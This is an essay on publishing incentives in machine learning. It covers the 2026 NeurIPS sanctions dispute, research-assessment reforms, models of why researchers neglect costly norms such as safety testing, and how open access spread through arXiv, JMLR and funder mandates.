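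Changing research interests explain some of the movement away from ACL venues. In one analysis, authors sending work on the same topics to different venues accounted for 58% of the rise at machine learning venues. But the topic categories were coarse, and about three-quarters of the papers fell under "Artificial Intelligence". With finer categories, authors who moved away from ACL venues had changed their topics more than those who stayed.

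### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, Chinese scientific bodies acted against NeurIPS by using their power to decide which papers count. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and must obey US sanctions law. On 23 March it released a handbook for the 2026 conference with a sanctions clause and a link to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. The tool covered many organisations whose papers the foundation could lawfully accept. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies shut out. The Wire China understood the rule to exclude their collaborators as well.

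Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously barred only those on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which the US government often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

The CCF responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (詹, 2026) reproduces the statement. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake. At universities that follow the list, NeurIPS papers could then stop counting towards a degree or promotion. On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation announced plans to remove NeurIPS from its own list, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported.

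On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, added two penalties. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped accepting funding applications from scholars who wanted to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would no longer count papers from that year's conference as "representative achievements" when researchers applied for its projects. The decision did not cover earlier NeurIPS papers or other funders' grants, and CAST said it would still recognise the academic influence of a paper that a Chinese scientific society had fairly assessed.

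NeurIPS backed down later that day. In an apology still on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026) page, the organisers said they had linked to the wrong tool after a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only those on the SDN list and anyone the conference reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with them.

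CAST did not withdraw its penalties in response. A Chinese scientist who had served as a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers that year because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different priorities. These two anonymous accounts cannot show how many people stayed away.

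NeurIPS had good reason to fear a boycott. China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the 2025 conference, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. The submission deadline was about six weeks away, and the conference had needed more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers the year before.

The organisers' explanation is also plausible. Global Times quotes the original clause as barring submissions from anyone on the SDN list. If the quotation is accurate, the clause and the link contradicted each other, which is consistent with a drafting mistake. The correction also restored the conference's previous position and made no further concessions to its critics. Before the reversal, NeurIPS had said that the policy was necessary to comply with US law, but it could have been sincerely mistaken.

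Protests from other countries may also have influenced the organisers. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for the conference although the rule did not affect her or her university. Other researchers wanted the foundation to leave the United States. The organisers also had a precedent for reading the law more narrowly. In 2004, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes.

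CAST's decision was probably not the main cause, since the foundation reversed its policy within hours and would have needed time to consult its lawyers. The CCF's threat, made two days earlier, is a more likely influence, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other protests or the discovery of a genuine error.

These bodies' power over authors is easier to see. Some Chinese researchers hesitated to submit even after NeurIPS lifted the broader restriction, because a paper's value to their careers no longer depended only on its reviewers. A body that recognises conferences could use the same power to support a publication norm, for instance by listing only conferences that require safety evaluations. The CCF used its power to defend Chinese institutions' right to submit papers, which the researchers it represents strongly supported, but they might be less supportive of a requirement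 that gave them more work.

### Attempts to change what counts

Two international agreements ask institutions to rely less on such measures. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, says that nobody should use journal impact factors to judge an individual's work in hiring, promotion or funding. A committee that judges a paper by the name NeurIPS is taking the same shortcut, even though conferences do not have impact factors in the usual sense. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a largely European group formed in 2022, go further by promising to base assessment mainly on expert judgement and to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index. Both agreements depend on the institutions that signed them to carry them out.

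The CRA has asked committees to evaluate researchers on only three to five papers. Authors who expect this have more reason to spend a month improving a good paper instead of writing another minor one. Shaw and colleagues also report two bolder proposals. John Hopcroft suggested judging researchers on three papers drawn at random from their publication lists, which would make every weak paper a risk. Brian Randell proposed a lifetime ration of only a few research articles per decade for each researcher.

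Shaw and colleagues say that the CRA's limit has not succeeded on its own because other institutions kept rewarding quantity. A department that stopped counting papers might fall in CSRankings, and its students would still have to apply for jobs at departments that count them.

Counting also has advantages. A committee with 200 applicants would have to read 1,000 papers to consider five from each, but it can count the entries on their publication lists in an afternoon. Candidates can check the result, and a fixed rule leaves less room for favouritism. Berger defends CSRankings on similar grounds, arguing that counts of papers at selective conferences are harder to manipulate than citation counts. Abandoning counts could make hiring less fair if committees relied more on the prestige of a candidate's university.

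A long list also evens out some of the luck in reviewing. Suppose one candidate's papers each have a 50% chance of acceptance and another's have a 25% chance. If both submit four papers once, the weaker candidate will have at least as many acceptances as the stronger one about 34% of the time. If both submit twelve, this falls to about 14%. Limiting the number of papers therefore helps only if the committee reads them, because a committee that only checks where they appeared would be judging from a smaller and noisier sample.

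In Hungary, Tapolcai and colleagues want committees to give conference papers more weight. They propose treating papers at A* conferences as equal to those in the top tenth of journals, and papers at A conferences as equal to those in the top quarter. They note that a co-author of one of this century's most influential papers would barely meet the country's minimum requirements for a doctorate, because most of his publications are conference papers. The change would help Hungarian computer scientists by recognising their field, even if it also encouraged them to chase A* papers.

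There is little evidence that any of these reforms has changed who gets hired. A university can sign DORA while its committees continue to look for familiar conference names. A fair test would compare the people a department shortlisted and hired before and after it changed its rules, but no such comparison appears to exist for machine learning. A related comparison may eventually be possible in Hungary, where the public funding contract of HUN-REN, the country's network of research institutes, began to include A and A* conference papers among its performance indicators in 2026.

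## Why researchers rarely adopt a costly norm alone

As long as committees count accepted papers, a researcher who follows a costly norm alone gives up time or acceptances that her competitors keep. Some researchers do it anyway, but four mechanisms help explain why most do not, even in a field full of conscientious people. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, and some have much better evidence than others.

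### Effort follows measurement

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides her effort among tasks when her employer can measure only some of the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this analysis to science in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, arguing that rewards for easily observed performance can displace valuable work that is harder to measure. The analysis assumes that the tasks compete for the same time and that pay depends on what the employer can measure, but not that anyone is lazy or dishonest.

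In a hypothetical case, a researcher has 30 days before a deadline and values an accepted paper at 10 units. Ten days of extra experiments would raise her chance of acceptance by 4 percentage points, the next ten by 2, and the last ten by 1, so the three blocks are worth 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 units to her. She also cares about misuse and values ten days of safety testing at 0.15 units, so she spends 20 days on experiments and ten on testing. If a tighter job market then doubles the value of a paper, the last ten days of experiments become worth 0.2 units, and she drops the safety testing even though she cares about misuse as much as before.

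A gatekeeper could reward the test too, but that works only if its reviewers can tell a careful test from a token one. Otherwise authors will work on whatever part of the test reviewers can see. The alternative is to weaken the reward for extra papers, as the Computing Research Association's proposed limit of three to five would.

### How weak methods spread without cheating

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) used a computer simulation to show that methods can also deteriorate when nobody responds to rewards. Laboratories whose methods produce more publications train more future laboratory heads, who keep the methods they learned.

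The simulation starts with 100 laboratories. Each has an effort level, *e*, between 1 and 100, which represents the rigour of its methods and starts at 75. Each also has a power, *W*, the probability that it detects an effect that really exists, which starts at 0.8. In the simplest version, every round has four steps:

1. Each laboratory begins a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(*e*). Rigorous work takes longer, so a laboratory with an effort of 75 begins a study in 62.5% of rounds, and one with an effort of 15 does so in 76.5%.
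2. The laboratory tests a hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability *W*, and a false one does so with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). With a power of 0.8, the false positive rate is 5% at an effort of 75 and 20% at an effort of 15.
3. The laboratory publishes every positive result and no negative ones, and earns one point for each publication.
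4. One laboratory closes and another opens. The program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten more and copies the one with the most points, occasionally making small random changes to the copy's traits.

Smaldino and McElreath ran their simulation 50 times for each setting, with a million rounds per run. When they held power constant and let effort change, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature. Under the model's formulas, a laboratory with an effort of 75 publishes about 0.078 papers per round, and 36% of its findings are false. At an effort of 15, it publishes about 0.199 papers per round, and 69% of its findings are false. The lower-effort laboratory is more likely to have successors because it publishes about two and a half times as much.

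Replication did not stop effort from falling in Smaldino and McElreath's model, although they made the conditions very favourable. Laboratories could publish every replication for half a point, and lost 100 points if one of their own findings failed to replicate. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Fixing the share at 50% only slowed the decline. A simpler simulation, in which laboratories had no successors, suggested why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest scorers were careless ones that had escaped detection. If the top few laboratories train most of the next generation, occasional checks may not be enough.

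Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated appeals from methodologists. Selecting researchers for how much they publish would produce this pattern, but large samples are also expensive, and researchers might have kept using small ones under any system of rewards.

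The simulation's result depends heavily on the assumption that effort only slows a laboratory down. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort also help laboratories choose better hypotheses. In their main example, a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true at the minimum effort of 1, a 13% chance at an effort of 2, and close to a 25% chance at very high effort. Careful science can then sustain itself, because a laboratory that cuts corners picks worse hypotheses, and its tests are still strict enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less. The careless outcome remains possible, and which one prevails depends on where the field starts. Giving every laboratory good hypotheses regardless of effort led back to careless science.

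Selection therefore works against a norm only if following it reduces a laboratory's output. Safety evaluations seldom help authors find better methods, so they probably get little of the protection from selection that Stewart and Plotkin describe.

### Races to publish first

Extra work also takes time, and a rival may publish in the meantime. Structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have unusually good records of such races. Their journals require authors to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which typically keeps it hidden for two to six months, until around publication. Two teams that deposited the same structure before either version became public were racing, usually without knowing it.

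In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. They compared the team whose structure came out first with the team that was "scooped", or beaten to publication. Both teams had essentially finished their work, and their characteristics did little to predict the winner, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the reward for being first.

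Losing hurt less than scientists tend to assume. Scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to be published, and their papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations, which still left the loser with 44% of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in less prominent journals. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen in a hypothetical race:

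| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations using the scientists' estimates and 0.6% using the archive's figures. A researcher who refuses to delay a paper for a safety test may be doing so because she greatly overestimates this loss.

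The effect on careers was more serious, especially for novices. Novices who lost a race received 34% fewer citations to their later work, and experienced scientists received 16% fewer. An unknown team that lost to a famous one received 35% of the pair's citations, while a famous team that lost to an unknown one received 54%. A norm that takes time is therefore riskier for people with the least secure careers.

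*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that racing also lowers the quality of the work. Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared structures near the top of the predicted range with those near the bottom. Structures near the top were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and they scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on objective measures of how well a structure fits the experimental data.

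Differences in size and complexity, which could make important proteins harder to work on, explained only a tenth of the quality gap. A gap of about half a standard deviation remained between projects led by the same scientist. Hill and Stein also studied publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many proteins as possible and who published papers on only 19% of their structures. As a protein's promise rose, quality fell less in these groups than in others. Their proteins were smaller and simpler on average, so the comparison isn't perfect. But in a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were told that a project was highly competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together these results are strong evidence that competition causes some of the damage. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion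 and $8.8 billion since 1971.

These effects may be larger or smaller in machine learning. A protein has one correct structure, while two machine learning groups can solve the same problem with different methods and both have something to publish. Machine learning researchers also post preprints, which most structural biologists rarely do, so they learn sooner what their rivals have finished.

Some journals have tried to slow the race to publish by still considering papers for a period after a rival has published. Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science* reports on a model by Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues in which such protection gives researchers more time to collect data, though Tiokhin warns that it is "no panacea". NeurIPS gives authors some similar protection by telling reviewers to disregard very recent preprints. Such protection does not stop another group from publishing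 a hazardous result that one author has held back.

### Waiting for others

A researcher's decision also depends on how many of her colleagues follow the norm. In a simple model, she complies when

*r*·*x* + *s* ≥ *c*

where *x* is the share of researchers who comply, *r* is the reputational reward she would receive if everyone complied, *s* is the gatekeeper's penalty for not complying, and *c* is the cost of complying. The reward grows with *x* because colleagues start to notice a missing safety test only when they have come to expect one.

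Suppose, for illustration, that an accepted paper is worth 10 units and following the norm cuts its chance of acceptance from 25% to 22%. The cost *c* is then 10 × 0.03, or 0.3 units. Let *r* be 0.5 and the penalty *s* be zero. If half of all researchers comply, each earns a reward of 0.25, which is less than the cost. Some stop complying, which shrinks the reward and leads more to stop, until nobody complies. If 70% comply, the reward is 0.35, which is more than the cost, so the others have reason to comply too. The tipping point is (*c* − *s*)/*r*, or 60%. A penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 20%.

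| Situation | *c* | *r* | *s* | Compliance sustains itself above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Norm made half as costly | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 30% |
| Penalty equal to the cost | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Weak reputational reward | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | No level |

In the first row, a researcher who complies when nobody else does loses 0.3 units and gets nothing in return. If everyone complied and the conference still accepted a quarter of its submissions, authors as a group would lose no acceptances, and each would have the same 25% chance as before. But any one author could raise that chance by about three percentage points by skipping the test. Researchers may therefore support a rule that binds all of them while declining to follow the same norm voluntarily.

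The penalty for ignoring the norm need not be severe if someone checks for violations. An author who ignores the norm has a 25% chance of earning 10 units, so a desk rejection loses her 2.5 units on average. If the conference checked a random 8% of papers and always caught violations, the expected penalty would be 0.2 units. At 12% it would be 0.3, and complying would be worthwhile even for someone acting alone. In practice, a rejected author can resubmit elsewhere, so the conference would have to check more papers than this.

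### When reviewers and conferences adapt

The threshold model treats reviewers' standards as fixed, but Liu and colleagues let authors and reviewers influence each other. Authors choose between exploratory research and less demanding work designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgements based on signs such as polished presentation. In the main example, a careful reviewer accepts 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and these rates are reversed for a quick reviewer. Producing an exploratory paper lowers an author's payoff by 0.2, producing an acceptance-oriented one lowers it by 0.1, and acceptance adds 1.

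When all reviewing is careful, exploratory work earns 0.45 units and acceptance-oriented work earns 0.35. Acceptance-oriented work, which takes less effort, earns more once quick assessments make up over a quarter of reviews. Reviewers prefer quick assessment once more than half of authors produce such papers, because the extra workload makes careful reading more burdensome. Either careful reviewing with exploratory work or quick assessment with acceptance-oriented work can therefore become established. The conference accepts 65% of papers in both cases, but the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39 if an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much as an exploratory one.

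These two stable outcomes mean that temporary support could have a permanent effect. When 80% of authors and reviewers started with bad habits, a reward for careful reviewing had to last 43 units of model time before careful reviewing and exploratory work could sustain each other without it. If the reward ended earlier, the old habits returned. Similarly, if a conference funds safety reviewers for one year, compliance might disappear the next, even though a longer programme could have succeeded. The model cannot be used to estimate how long a programme should last, because its time units do not correspond to months or years and Liu and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration.

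Conferences also have to consider how authors will react. *The Publication Choice Problem* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) models researchers who divide a fixed amount of time among venues of differing prestige. A venue's prestige is the average standing of the people who publish there, weighted by how many papers each publishes. Researchers choose where to publish, their choices change each venue's prestige, and they choose again. In simulations from 50 random starting points, their choices settled within seven rounds. Stronger researchers published more at the most competitive venue, though not always more papers in total.

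The model does not include publication norms, and it folds the risk of rejection into the cost of publishing. It still suggests that a conference that alone demands a safety evaluation would lose prestige if the strongest researchers left, but not necessarily if it only received fewer submissions. If well-equipped laboratories can meet the requirement easily and weaker groups cannot, the conference could even gain prestige, but students working alone would be worse off. Wang and colleagues also found that when a highly competitive venue labelled some papers as "spotlights", the ordinary papers at every venue lost prestige.

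### Conviction and other objections

Many researchers follow costly norms because they think it is right. Smaldino and McElreath say that most scientists probably want to discover the truth, and that in some fields the esteem of colleagues may be enough to protect good methods. The threshold model can include conviction as an amount subtracted from a researcher's cost of complying. Suppose 30% of researchers care enough to comply whatever others do. With the illustrative figures and no penalty, complying would earn everyone else only 0.15, so compliance would stay at 30%. A penalty of 0.2 would raise the total to 0.35, which is enough for the rest to comply. The same penalty would have no effect in a field where nobody complied to begin with.

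Selection could reduce the share of researchers who follow a norm out of conviction, but only slowly if the norm lowers their output slightly. If following it cut their acceptance rate from 25% to 22%, they would publish 12% fewer papers. Suppose laboratories trained successors in proportion to their accepted papers, and successors always copied their supervisors. A group of followers that began as half the field would then shrink to 47% after one generation and 35% after five. Teaching and persuasion could easily outweigh that decline. The collapse in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation was so complete because carelessness multiplied a laboratory's output.

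Some norms have also spread without penalties. The threshold model predicts this when following a norm benefits researchers on balance, as posting a preprint usually does. It can also happen when researchers care about the opinions of only a few colleagues. If a researcher cares mainly about the views of 200 people in her specialty, a 60% threshold is reached once 120 of them adopt the norm, even if the rest of machine learning ignores it. Advocates may therefore do better by concentrating on one specialty than by recruiting the same number of people across the field.

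A more serious weakness is that most of this account rests on models with assumed parameter values. Hill and Stein measured real behaviour, but in another science. A conference could estimate *c* fairly directly by asking a random half of its authors to follow a norm and comparing the two halves' acceptance rates. The reputational reward is harder to measure, because it depends on what colleagues would think of someone in a field where nearly everyone complied.

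## How open access spread in machine learning and stalled elsewhere

Machine learning researchers made their papers free to read even though no gatekeeper penalised those who didn't. In most other sciences, open access (making papers free for anyone to read online) has depended on grant conditions, an act of the US Congress and large payments to publishers, and many papers still require a subscription.

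A paper can become free by four routes, which differ mainly in who pays.

| Route | Who pays | What the author does |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in a repository | The repository's funders, while libraries keep subscribing to the journal | Uploads a copy, sometimes after a delay |
| Journal paid by authors | The author, usually from a grant | Pays an article processing charge |
| Journal free to authors and readers | Volunteers and the institutions that host it | Nothing extra |
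| Agreement between a library and a publisher | The author's university | Publishes from a university that has signed |

Publishers often embargo the repository copy, typically for six or twelve months, so that libraries still need the subscription. An article processing charge is due once a journal accepts the paper. In its *Journal pricing FAQs*, Springer Nature offers to send the invoice to a funder or university that has agreed to pay it. According to Cambridge University Press's *Fees and pricing* for one of its open journals, library agreements often cover the charge, and other authors can apply for waivers and discounts. Hybrid journals sell subscriptions but make individual papers open access for a fee.

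### How machine learning papers became free

Paul Ginsparg, a physicist, started arXiv in 1991 on a computer under his desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where it received about ten papers a month. Cornell University began hosting it in 2001, according to NISO (2026), a standards body for publishers and libraries. Computer scientists got their own section in 1998 but mostly posted papers on their home pages. Charles Sutton and Linan Gong, in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science* (2017), found that arXiv held 23% of 2017 papers from the most selective computing conferences, up from 1% ten years earlier. In machine learning, the share was over 60%.

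The field's main journal changed earlier and more abruptly. In 2000 that journal was *Machine Learning*, which the Dutch company Kluwer sold to institutions for $1,050 a year. That year Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). She followed the example of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had charged neither readers nor authors since 1993. In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board publicly resigned and endorsed JMLR. Their letter, which Jordan (2001) sent out as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among its signatories. They argued that authors, who received none of *Machine Learning*'s income, should at least get the widest possible circulation. JMLR let authors keep their copyright and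 post copies wherever they liked.

Kluwer had already made some concessions. Robert Holte, the editor of *Machine Learning*, replied that authors could now put papers on their own websites, and that Kluwer made accepted papers free online until they appeared in print. He added that a third of the board had stayed. Stevan Harnad, a leading advocate of repositories, forwarded this reply in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* (2001) and called the resignations unnecessary. He argued that if all authors posted copies of their papers, readers would have free access to the contents of the world's 20,000 or so peer-reviewed journals without anyone having to found a rival to each one. Machine learning researchers ended up with a free journal and a habit of posting copies of their papers.

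Kluwer defended its journal mainly on reputation, calling its prestige "unequalled" in KDnuggets' *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001). Holte told the *Boston Globe* that JMLR had no track record yet, and the newspaper added that tenure committees already knew what a paper in *Machine Learning* was worth. This disadvantage did not last long. According to JMLR's own history, which reprints the *Globe* article, it came first among 74 artificial intelligence journals in the 2002 citation rankings. Ten years later it was eighth of 108, and *Machine Learning* was 33rd.

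Most of the field's work appears at conferences, so their proceedings mattered more to open access than either journal did. In 2006 Neil Lawrence proposed that JMLR host workshop proceedings online. The series started in 2007 and now publishes ICML's papers as *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. NeurIPS and ICLR also put their papers online for free.

### Why it lasted

JMLR cost very little to run. In *An efficient journal* (Blogs.Harvard, 2012), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated that it had spent about $6.50 per article on an accountant, web hosting and clerical help. Publishers' average revenue was around $5,000 per article. Authors typeset their own papers, and only the reviewers copy-edited them.

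Shieber's estimate leaves out by far the largest cost, the time of editors and reviewers. Subscription journals also get most of their reviewing free, but many pay editors and support staff. On the Liblicense mailing list in 2004, the editor of another journal estimated that each published article took about six hours of staff time and another six of the editor's own. Each rejected article took the editor two to three hours. At that rate, the editor of a journal that accepts one paper in five would spend eight to twelve hours on rejected papers for every article published.

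Anderson also found that JMLR had lost its tax-exempt status after filing its paperwork late, and he took this as proof that a journal needs professional staff. Kaelbling attributed the lapse to minor incompetence on her part. Shieber had an interest in the dispute, since his one-man company sold the journal's printed edition, but he did not claim that every field could copy JMLR. Its editors could write their own submission software, its authors were used to typesetting, and their universities covered the overheads.

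Volunteers have found the work harder as the field has grown. Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR*, reported that the journal published 290 papers in 2021 with 1,938 active reviewers and one paid employee, a part-time assistant. MIT provided free storage that would otherwise have cost about $100 a month, or roughly $4 per paper. But the median wait for a first set of reviews had reached 187 days. The action editors, who choose reviewers and decide on papers, had an average of 11.7 submissions each in 2020, up from 4.5 in 2010.

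Posting a preprint benefits a researcher even if nobody else does it, but a new journal needs enough authors willing to publish there before it has a reputation. JMLR got past this stage because well-known researchers moved together. A large number of supporters would not have been enough on its own. In the same year, about 30,000 scientists, led partly by the Nobel laureate Harold Varmus, pledged to boycott journals that did not distribute their papers freely, but the coalition softened its position before the end of autumn. The forty editors already ran a journal's reviewing and could move that work to JMLR. Most of the 30,000 would have had to give up the journals their careers depended on, and they had no comparable free journals to publish in.

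When researchers abandon a prestigious journal, those with the least secure jobs can lose the most. Mustafa Ozbilgin co-wrote a study of a walkout from the journal *Gender, Work & Organization*. In Times Higher Education's *‘Hypocritical’ journal walkout ‘left junior researchers in lurch’*, he said that many early-career researchers were explicitly encouraged to withdraw papers that could have helped them find academic jobs, and that many still had no job nine months later. The walkout's leaders were often professors with secure contracts. Ozbilgin is a critic of the protest, and the researchers without jobs might not have found them anyway. Still, JMLR's founders probably exposed students to less risk, because a machine learning student could build a reputation through conference papers.

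Senior researchers also have limited time to give to open access. On his blog, Earning My Turns (2007), the computational linguist Fernando Pereira discussed a colleague's call for "people with white hair" to commit themselves to it. He supported the aim but replied that many such people were already overloaded with administrative work. He thought the Association for Computational Linguistics was wasting much of its leaders' time on obsolete ways of publishing. The association's conference papers are now free as well.

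### Whether free papers get more citations

Early evidence from computing that freely available papers were cited more gave authors another reason to post theirs online. In *Nature* in 2001, Steve Lawrence of the NEC Research Institute compared about 120,000 computing conference papers. Those freely available online averaged 7.03 citations, while the others averaged 2.74. But authors may have been more likely to post their best papers, and the most prominent researchers may have been the quickest to go online.

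In a randomised trial published in the *BMJ* in 2008, Philip Davis and colleagues, rather than the articles' authors, determined which articles would be free. They made 247 of 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals free on publication. In the first six months, readers downloaded the full text of the free articles 89% more often. After about a year, 59% of the free articles had at least one citation, compared with 63% of the others. Davis reported a larger trial in 2011, covering 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The free articles again reached more readers but had no more citations than the others after three years.

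These trials are the best evidence on whether free access itself causes citations, because the free articles were chosen at random. But any effect was likely to be small under the trials' conditions. Most researchers who might cite a physiology paper work at institutions that subscribe to the journal, and the physiology journals made all their articles free after a year. In machine learning, the free copy often appears months before the official one, so posting it also gives other researchers more time to find and use the work.

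In 2010, Yassine Gargouri, Harnad and colleagues compared papers that authors had chosen to post with papers from four institutions that required posting, and found a citation advantage of similar size in both groups. Many authors ignored the requirement, so the second group may still be partly self-selected. Allison Langham-Putrow, Caitlin Bakker and Amy Riegelman reviewed 134 studies in 2021 and found that 64 reported an advantage, 37 reported none and 32 reported one only in part of their sample.

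In computing, Sergey Feldman, Kyle Lo and Waleed Ammar (2018) compared papers posted on arXiv before a conference accepted them with papers posted afterwards. The early papers had 65% more citations in the following year, even after adjustment for the authors' standing, the conference and the time online. The researchers warned that this was not a causal estimate, so posting early may not bring a student more citations. Yanai Elazar and colleagues later studied ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 and found that posting before review had at most a small effect on a paper's chance of acceptance.

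### The pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence*

In 2018 machine learning researchers tried to defend free access by boycotting a new subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which Springer Nature had announced for January 2019. On 28 April Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University released a pledge not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. The pledge rejects both closed access and author fees, and states that virtually all of the field's main outlets charged neither readers nor authors.

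Researchers quickly signed the boycott. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) counted 2,160 signatures by the following Tuesday, and Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018) quotes a *Science* report of about 3,000 by 15 May. The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) cites unnamed sources who said that 23 researchers at DeepMind had signed. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had published its work on the program AlphaGo in *Nature*.

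Dietterich told Retraction Watch that he hoped to stop an expensive closed journal from becoming established. He would have counted it a success if Springer Nature had made the journal free or decided it was not viable. Instead, the journal opened on schedule and still sells subscriptions. Authors can now pay to make a paper free to read. Kwon's *For a Hefty Fee, Nature Journals Offer Open-Access Publishing* reported the charge as €9,500 when Springer Nature introduced it across its *Nature*-branded journals. The journal's impact factor for 2021 was about 26.

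The pledge also opposed the journal's adoption as an "outlet of record" for machine learning, and the journal has not become one. dblp's *Nature Machine Intelligence, Volume 6* (2024) lists eight research articles in the January issue. Seven applied machine learning to problems such as designing drug molecules, assessing antibodies and steering a microrobot, and only one was mainly about how neural networks learn. Later issues that year followed a similar pattern, although they also included an analysis of 32,111 model cards (short reports on AI models) and an audit of dataset licences. Well-known machine learning researchers, including Max Welling and Li Fei-Fei, published in the journal that year.

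The pledge probably had little to do with this. The journal's editors had said from the start that they wanted to connect different fields, and machine learning researchers already had free venues that their colleagues respected more. Most would have stayed away without the pledge, so they gave up very little by signing it.

A biologist who uses machine learning, by contrast, may face a hiring committee that has never heard of ICML but will recognise *Nature*. Springer Nature knew that this recognition was valuable. During the boycott, Times Higher Education reported in *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) that the company had just told investors how it used its brand and impact factors to charge premium prices.

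### What it took in other fields

Biomedical researchers have had a free archive, PubMed Central, since 2000, but most did not use it until they were required to. In May 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, asked the researchers it supports to deposit their accepted manuscripts there within a year of publication. Early in 2006 NIH told Congress that researchers had deposited fewer than 4% of these manuscripts.

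Congress required researchers to deposit NIH-funded papers in the archive from April 2008. By 2012, about three-quarters of these papers were deposited as required. NIH then announced that from 2013 it would delay the next instalment of a grant if papers funded by that grant were missing from the archive. Depositing a paper took no more effort than it had in 2005, but researchers now had a financial reason to do it. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* that authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for release in May 2013, about twice the monthly average of the year before.

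Open access requirements work less well if funders do not check compliance. *Do Authors Comply When Funders Enforce Open Access to Research?* (2018), by Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto, examined more than a million papers covered by funders' open access rules and found that about two-thirds were free to read. The share was around 90% for NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that, like NIH, withheld money from researchers who did not comply. It was about a quarter for Canada's funder of social sciences and humanities. Enforcement is not the only difference between these funders, since medicine had a well-run archive and other fields often did not.

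In August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy instructed all federal agencies to remove the delay and make the papers they fund free on publication by the end of 2025. NIH adopted the rule early, for manuscripts accepted from 1 July 2025. NIH charges nothing to deposit a manuscript, but some publishers still impose an embargo on it, and an author may come under pressure to buy the journal's open access option instead.

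In 2018, a group of European national research funders launched Plan S, which required the researchers they supported to make papers free to read as soon as they were published, starting in 2021. Researchers could publish in an open access journal, or in a subscription journal if they immediately put a copy in a repository. For a time they could also use a journal that was converting to open access under a library agreement. Based on 2017 figures, the plan would cover only about 6% of the world's research articles, but about a third of those in *Nature* and *Science*, so publishers of prestigious journals had to respond. Many did so by offering authors open access for a fee.

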